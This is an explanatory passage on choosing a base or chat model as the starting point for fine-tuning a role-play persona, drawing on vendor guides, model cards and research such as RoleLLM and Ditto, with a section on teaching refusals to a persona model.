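Developers choose between a base model and a chat model for practical reasons, such as how many training examples they have, what a model can already do, and which models a service lets them train. Few of their guides and model cards mention leftover assistant behavior, and even fewer cite an experiment on it.

### Advice in fine-tuning guides

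In *What Model Should I Use for Fine-tuning?*, Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, says developers should generally use a base model if they have more than 1,000 rows of data and a chat model if they have fewer than 300, and that either works in between. A chat model already follows instructions, so a small dataset only has to add the new behavior. A base model has to learn both how to converse and how to be Joost from the same examples.

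Unsloth cites no experiments for these thresholds, and published experiments only partly support them. With 732 and 858 examples, both in the middle range, Zhu and colleagues found no reliable difference between starting from a base model and starting from a chat model. Far above 1,000 examples, the results are mixed. Simulated users sounded more human when training started from a base model, while characters described in the prompt scored slightly higher when it started from a chat model. The number of rows is also a rough measure of data size, because a row could be one of Joost's six-word answers or a 650-word passage from a novel. On the same page, Unsloth also suggests beginning with a chat model because it needs less data, and training both kinds when possible.

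Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs the Tinker service for fine-tuning open models, recommends chat models for specific tasks in *Models & Pricing*. It recommends base models for research on post-training, or for developers who run the whole of post-training themselves. An older Thinking Machines page, *Model Lineup*, recommends base models only for those two purposes. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Base or Instruct version of LLM for fine tuning?* recommends a chat model unless the developer needs to adapt it to a new domain or change its alignment significantly. Joost could count as an exception, since he needs a different identity, style and set of opinions. But the person who started the thread wanted to classify text, and neither Thinking Machines page discusses personas.

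Computing cost is a weak reason to prefer either starting point for a project of this size. In November 2026, Tinker listed the base and chat versions of Qwen3.5 9B at the same price, $1.463 per million training tokens. Three passes over Joost's roughly 100,000 tokens would cost about 44 cents with either one. Data is the larger expense, because someone has to write or check every line. If a base model needs several times as many examples to learn to converse, most of the added expense is in writing them.

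### Services that offer few base models or none

Some developers can't choose their starting point. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires training data in chat format, and its examples start from GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI calls the starting model a "base model", but GPT-4.1 is a chat model in the sense used here. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 well-made examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. So few examples can plausibly be enough only because the model can already hold a conversation.

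In a forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who trains GPT-4.1 to create characters says that a prompt and retrieved documents weren't enough for a consistent personality. This is a reason to fine-tune, but starting from a chat model came with the service. A user in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, pointed out that GPT-4.1 and its variants were the only models available for supervised fine-tuning.

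This route is now closing. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, and active customers can create new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Base models are also getting scarcer on Tinker. In June 2026, Thinking Machines retired seven, including the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. By November, Tinker listed only two base models, both from the Qwen3.5 family, and offered the matching chat version only for the 9B model. Developers with their own hardware can still download many other base models.

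Google's *Full model fine-tune using Hugging Face Transformers*, which may be the closest thing to an official persona guide, shows how to train Gemma, Google's family of open models, on dialogue for characters in a mobile game. A user called hakon5 seems to have followed it to train MyGemmaNPC. According to hakon5's *Model Card for MyGemmaNPC*, the model started from the chat version of Gemma 3 270M, but the card doesn't explain why. None of these companies' guides explains how to replace a chat model's name and self-description, which Joost would need.

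### Working turn-taking

A conversational model has to stop when its turn is over. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher and writer, considers base models useful for further training but usually inconvenient for chat, because they may continue a user's message instead of answering it.

A small test supports this reason for starting from a chat model, but also shows that the skill can depend on the chat template. Felladrin's *SmolLM2-135M-Heretic-RP* (2026) describes a hobbyist's role-play model built on a chat model with 135 million parameters. Felladrin tested the model before and after role-play training in six scenarios that used the chat template and six written as plain transcripts, with each speaker's name before the line.

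| Scenarios out of six | Original chat model | After role-play training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template: wrote the human's turn | 0 | 0 |
| Plain transcript: wrote the human's turn | 5 | 1 |
| Plain transcript: stopped without being cut off | 1 | 6 |

The original model already took turns correctly with the template, but with plain names it usually wrote both sides of the conversation, much as a base model would. Each count comes from one run of six scenarios, but the change from 1 to 6 in the last row would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. In a second run, with a compressed copy of the trained model, the count of human turns fell to 0.

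Starting from a chat model may offer less of an advantage if a developer replaces the chat template's markers with labels such as "Passenger" and "Joost". Tests by Binz and colleagues suggest that this change might also weaken the assistant. If the markers trigger both turn-taking and the assistant's voice, a developer who removes them has to teach turn-taking again, although Felladrin did so without much trouble.

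Another reason to start from a chat model is that it may already be able to follow instructions and use tools. For example, it may be able to request a weather report in the format that a program expects, while a base model would have to learn the format from examples like the ones OpenAI's guide gives as training data. The evidence for this advantage comes mainly from tasks without personas. The closest evidence with personas is an experiment by Naous and colleagues, in which models trained from chat models kept to the intent in their prompts better than models trained from base models. An agent test of the personas trained by Maiya and colleagues also suggests a drawback, because much of the character disappeared from the emails that the agents wrote.

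### Two small role-play models by one maker

Felladrin also built a role-play model, *Minueza-3-95M-RP*, from a base model, training it in two stages. The first was continued pretraining (more next-token prediction) on 123 million tokens, of which 37% were role-play transcripts, 39% fiction, and 24% educational web pages, included to limit forgetting. The second was SFT on 16,093 conversations, with the character's description in the system prompt.

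Both model cards include a reply to a user who asks Iris, a cheerful librarian who hates interruptions during tea, for a book about the old harbor. The model fine-tuned from a chat model replied, "A classic! The harbor is one of my favorite places to read." The one fine-tuned from a base model replied, "The old harbor is a beautiful place with many interesting sights and sounds." This second reply reads like a travel brochure and doesn't mention a book.

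Starting from a base model did not prevent a bland, helpful voice in this example. But the comparison is weak evidence about starting points. The base model is smaller, at 95 million parameters, and was trained on only about 2 billion tokens in total. The training data and generation settings also differ, and there is only one reply from each model.

Felladrin reports weak personas from both starting points. The model fine-tuned from a base model often gives two characters the same voice and drops traits from their descriptions. The one fine-tuned from a chat model "will answer as a generic assistant" when it can't maintain a persona, which Felladrin blames on its small size.

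The data may have contributed to this. For the chat start, about 22% of the documents came from the dataset that had taught the original model to be an assistant. Felladrin added them so that the model wouldn't treat every conversation as role-play. For the base start, 9,000 of the 16,093 conversations were general instructions, creative writing and factual questions, partly from datasets named after Claude models. Some assistant behavior was therefore intended in both projects. Joost's developer wouldn't need it unless Joost also had to work as an ordinary chatbot.

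Felladrin presents the first model as an example of fine-tuning someone else's published checkpoint, and the second as a demonstration of what a tiny model trained from scratch can do. He doesn't give leftover assistant behavior as a reason for the choice in either card.

### RoleLLM and the choice of language

Research teams have also chosen a starting model for reasons unrelated to the persona. In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained models to play 95 English-speaking characters and 5 Chinese ones. They used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-7B, a base model, for English and ChatGLM2-6B, a chat model, for Chinese. They say they picked ChatGLM for a later bilingual experiment because LLaMA supports Chinese less well, which probably explains the original choice too.

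Character training raised the ROUGE-L score of LLaMA's replies from 16.9 to 36.2 and of ChatGLM2's from 40.3 to 45.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. LLaMA, the base model, started lower because it had never learned to answer questions, and the two models were tested in different languages, so its larger gain doesn't show that base models learn characters better.

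The English result does show that a model trained from a base start can roughly match a prompted GPT-4 without separate assistant training. Human judges preferred the trained LLaMA to GPT-4 in 52% of comparisons. Vicuna, a larger chat model built from LLaMA but not trained on these characters, won only 23%. However, GPT models wrote the training replies, so LLaMA still learned from chat models' prose. Wang, Peng and colleagues removed replies that revealed a model had written them, such as those beginning "As a language model", but this wouldn't remove the assistant's style.

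They also trained a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which scored 44.7 in English. Its lead over the base start's 36.2 can't be credited to chat training alone, because the chat model came from a newer generation and was almost twice as large, and the researchers found that larger models did better at role-play.

### Why Ditto needed a chat model

Ditto has a model write its own role-play data, so it needs a model that can follow instructions. In *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected profiles of 3,902 characters from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They gave each profile to a chat model and had it write questions for the character, including some that the character shouldn't be able to answer. The model then answered the questions in character, with the profile in its prompt. For training, the researchers replaced the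 profile with a brief introduction, so the model had to rely on information about the character from its earlier training.

The Ditto experiments used Qwen-Chat models trained without role-play data, so that any improvement would come from Ditto. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. For identity, it read a conversation and chose which of four characters was speaking. For knowledge, it scored the facts from 1 to 10. The last test measured how often the model correctly chose whether to answer or reject a question, given what the character could know.

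| Model size | Identity: before | After | Knowledge: before | After | Rejection: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 0.60 | 0.78 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 7B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 3.87 | 4.97 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.52 | 0.90 | 4.15 | 6.03 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 72B | 0.54 | 0.90 | 4.92 | 6.64 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The identity test, like the classifier of Maiya and colleagues, can't detect the assistant, because "an AI assistant" was not among the four choices. The rejection test is more useful for detecting what remains of the assistant. One example asks Harry Potter to write a sorting program in Python, which an assistant would do but Harry shouldn't be able to. Joost's spreadsheet problem is a similar test. Even the best Ditto model made the wrong decision on 18% of the rejection test, though some of the errors may have been refusals of questions that the character could have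 answered.

In a second experiment, Lu, Yu and colleagues trained each of the four models on dialogues written by each of the others. Identity improved even when the model that wrote the dialogues was weaker than the one trained on them. Knowledge depended mostly on the model being trained, and data from a much stronger model helped only a little. They conclude that a model easily learns a role's style from examples, but its own abilities limit what it can know about the role.

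Ditto's approach may not require starting from a chat model, because only the writing step needs a model that follows instructions. A chat model could write the dialogues, and a base model from the same family, with much the same knowledge from pretraining, could learn from them. The PersonaFactory results suggest that the base model would then pick up any assistant habits in the dialogues. The Ditto researchers trained only chat models, so they didn't test this.

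### Reasons for a base model

The main argument for starting from a base model is that it has less of an assistant to remove. Naous et al. and Kang et al. both make this argument for simulated users, and the detector scores after fine-tuning support it for that purpose. For a character such as Joost, the evidence is indirect.

Base models also have a wider range of style, which matters more for a varied cast of customers or passengers than for a single character such as a cook. No published experiment seems to have trained a varied cast from both a base model and a chat model and counted how many distinct voices remained.

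Finally, a base model lets the developer choose the conversation format. For their English characters, Wang, Peng and colleagues marked the instruction, the input and the response with headings that don't contain the word "assistant". Joost's developer could name the speakers instead. Compatibility with other software limits this choice. When training from the base model, Felladrin used ChatML for the second stage so that the result would work with ordinary chat programs. ChatML is a widely used template that labels the model's turn "assistant".

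### Recipes between the two

Several recipes add a step before persona training or combine the two checkpoints.

Felladrin's recipe for starting from a base model is to continue pretraining before SFT. Joost's developer could first train a base model on sailors' memoirs, ship's logs and sea novels, and then on conversations. The first step makes sailors more likely in the model's mixture of speakers before it has learned any chat format.

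Felladrin's results show the recipe did little harm. The score on a combined set of general tests was 10.67 for the base model, 10.40 after continued pretraining and 10.77 after SFT, each with a standard error of about 0.7. These tests don't measure character, and there is no SFT-only version to compare, so the results don't show whether the fiction improved the role-play.

RoleLLM suggests that stopping after the first step can hurt performance. Training directly on dialogue from film and television scripts lowered LLaMA's score from 16.9 to 8.1 and ChatGLM2's from 40.3 to 17.9. The paper attributes the drops to noise in the scripts. The test may also have been unfair to this training, because it compared most replies with reference answers written by GPT models, which don't read like film dialogue.

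**Transferring a weight change.** A developer can train the persona into the base model, subtract the original base weights and add the difference to the chat model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{Joost}} = \theta_{\mathrm{chat}} + (\theta_{\mathrm{base+persona}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}})$$

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. The two models must have the same architecture, and the chat model should be derived from the base model. The appeal is that the persona data doesn't have to teach conversation, because the chat model supplies that skill.

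The result still contains the whole of the assistant's training. If Δ is the change that each kind of training makes to the base weights, the formula is the case λ = 1 of

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \Delta_{\mathrm{persona}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\mathrm{assistant}}$$

With λ = 0, this is the same as starting from the base model. Training directly on the chat model can push down the assistant's replies wherever they compete with Joost's. Training on the base model has fewer such replies to push down, so transferring the resulting change to the chat model might keep more of the assistant. Lowering λ could weaken the assistant, but it could also weaken the skills that came with it. No one seems to have published a test of this on a persona, though it would take little compute because the developer could try many values of λ without retraining.

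**Shaping the persona during mid-training.** Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on selected data, before any post-training. A developer could add texts by and about Joost at this stage, so that he is already a familiar character when the model learns to converse. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives this approach mixed support. Early exposure worked better than late exposure in its experiment, but most developers can add text only to a finished or nearly finished base model. The experiment also didn't test a persona that has to displace the assistant.

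The developer could also replace the assistant by running all of post-training on a base model with Joost as the only speaker. AI companies do something similar when they design an assistant's personality. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* cites Anthropic's account of Claude 3, in which character training was part of the process that turned the predictive model into an assistant. Lambert adds that such methods were largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. The lecture's persona examples start from a finished chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

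For Joost, this would mean rewriting a general dataset in his voice. A dataset the size of OLMo 2's is too large to rewrite by hand, so a chat model would probably have to do it, and that model's style could come back through the rewritten text. But the recipe covers far more subjects than a few thousand conversations about food and ships. If residue survives mainly on subjects that the persona data leave out, as the SFT argument implies, this option should leave the fewest gaps, though it is also the most expensive.

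### What a base start must learn about safety

A chat model usually declines some dangerous requests before persona training begins. Lambert shows how five personas trained on the same Llama chat model answer someone who asks where to buy steroids. The personas include a sarcastic, a poetic and a protective one, and all five still decline, each in its own manner. The example covers only one question and one model, but it suggests that a persona can change the wording of a refusal without removing it.

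A base model does not reliably refuse requests, and fine-tuning it on persona data may not teach it to. Google Cloud advises against using the pretrained versions of Gemma without some tuning. When Wang, Peng and colleagues cleaned the data for RoleLLM, they deleted every reply in which the model declined to answer. This makes sense for characters who should always have something to say, but it left no examples of refusal in the data used to fine-tune their base model, and they recommend separate moderation tools for anyone who uses the models.

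Joost's developer would need to write the missing examples. If a passenger asks how to hide sleeping pills in a shipmate's stew, Joost might say, "No. And you don't eat in my galley again." If someone talks about jumping overboard, he should stop being gruff and send for help. The data should also include harmless questions about knives, rat poison and strong drink, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever such words appear. The refusals should vary in wording, since Huang and colleagues found that safety training on one fixed reply wore off faster.

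Starting from a chat model doesn't make this work unnecessary. Lu, Yu and colleagues warn that Ditto's models, which all began as chat models, may have only minimal safety training and could produce harmful text. Someone had already removed the refusals from the chat model Felladrin used, and the role-play data for both models contained violent and sexual material that neither filter removed. No published study seems to have compared how often the same persona refuses when trained from a base model and from a chat model, so the size of the safety advantage is unknown.

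### Common goals and starting points

| Goal | Usual start | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant with a distinctive manner | Chat | Keeps its skills and refusals | Works in several chat models; no base comparison |
| Many characters, each described in the prompt | Chat | Follows descriptions well | Controlled comparison; small advantage |
| Simulated human users | Both | Base sounds more human; chat keeps to its instructions | Controlled comparison, one run per condition; later systems vary |
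| One fixed character, such as Joost | Usually chat | Less data; turn-taking already works | Guides and very small tests |
| Fewer than 300 examples | Chat | No need to teach conversation | Unsloth's rule; no experiment cited |
| A character that uses tools | Chat | Already knows the formats | No persona comparison |
| A new conversation format | Base | No template habits to replace | Felladrin's 12 scenarios, on a chat model only |
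| Research on post-training | Base | Full control over later stages | Thinking Machines' advice; follows from the purpose |
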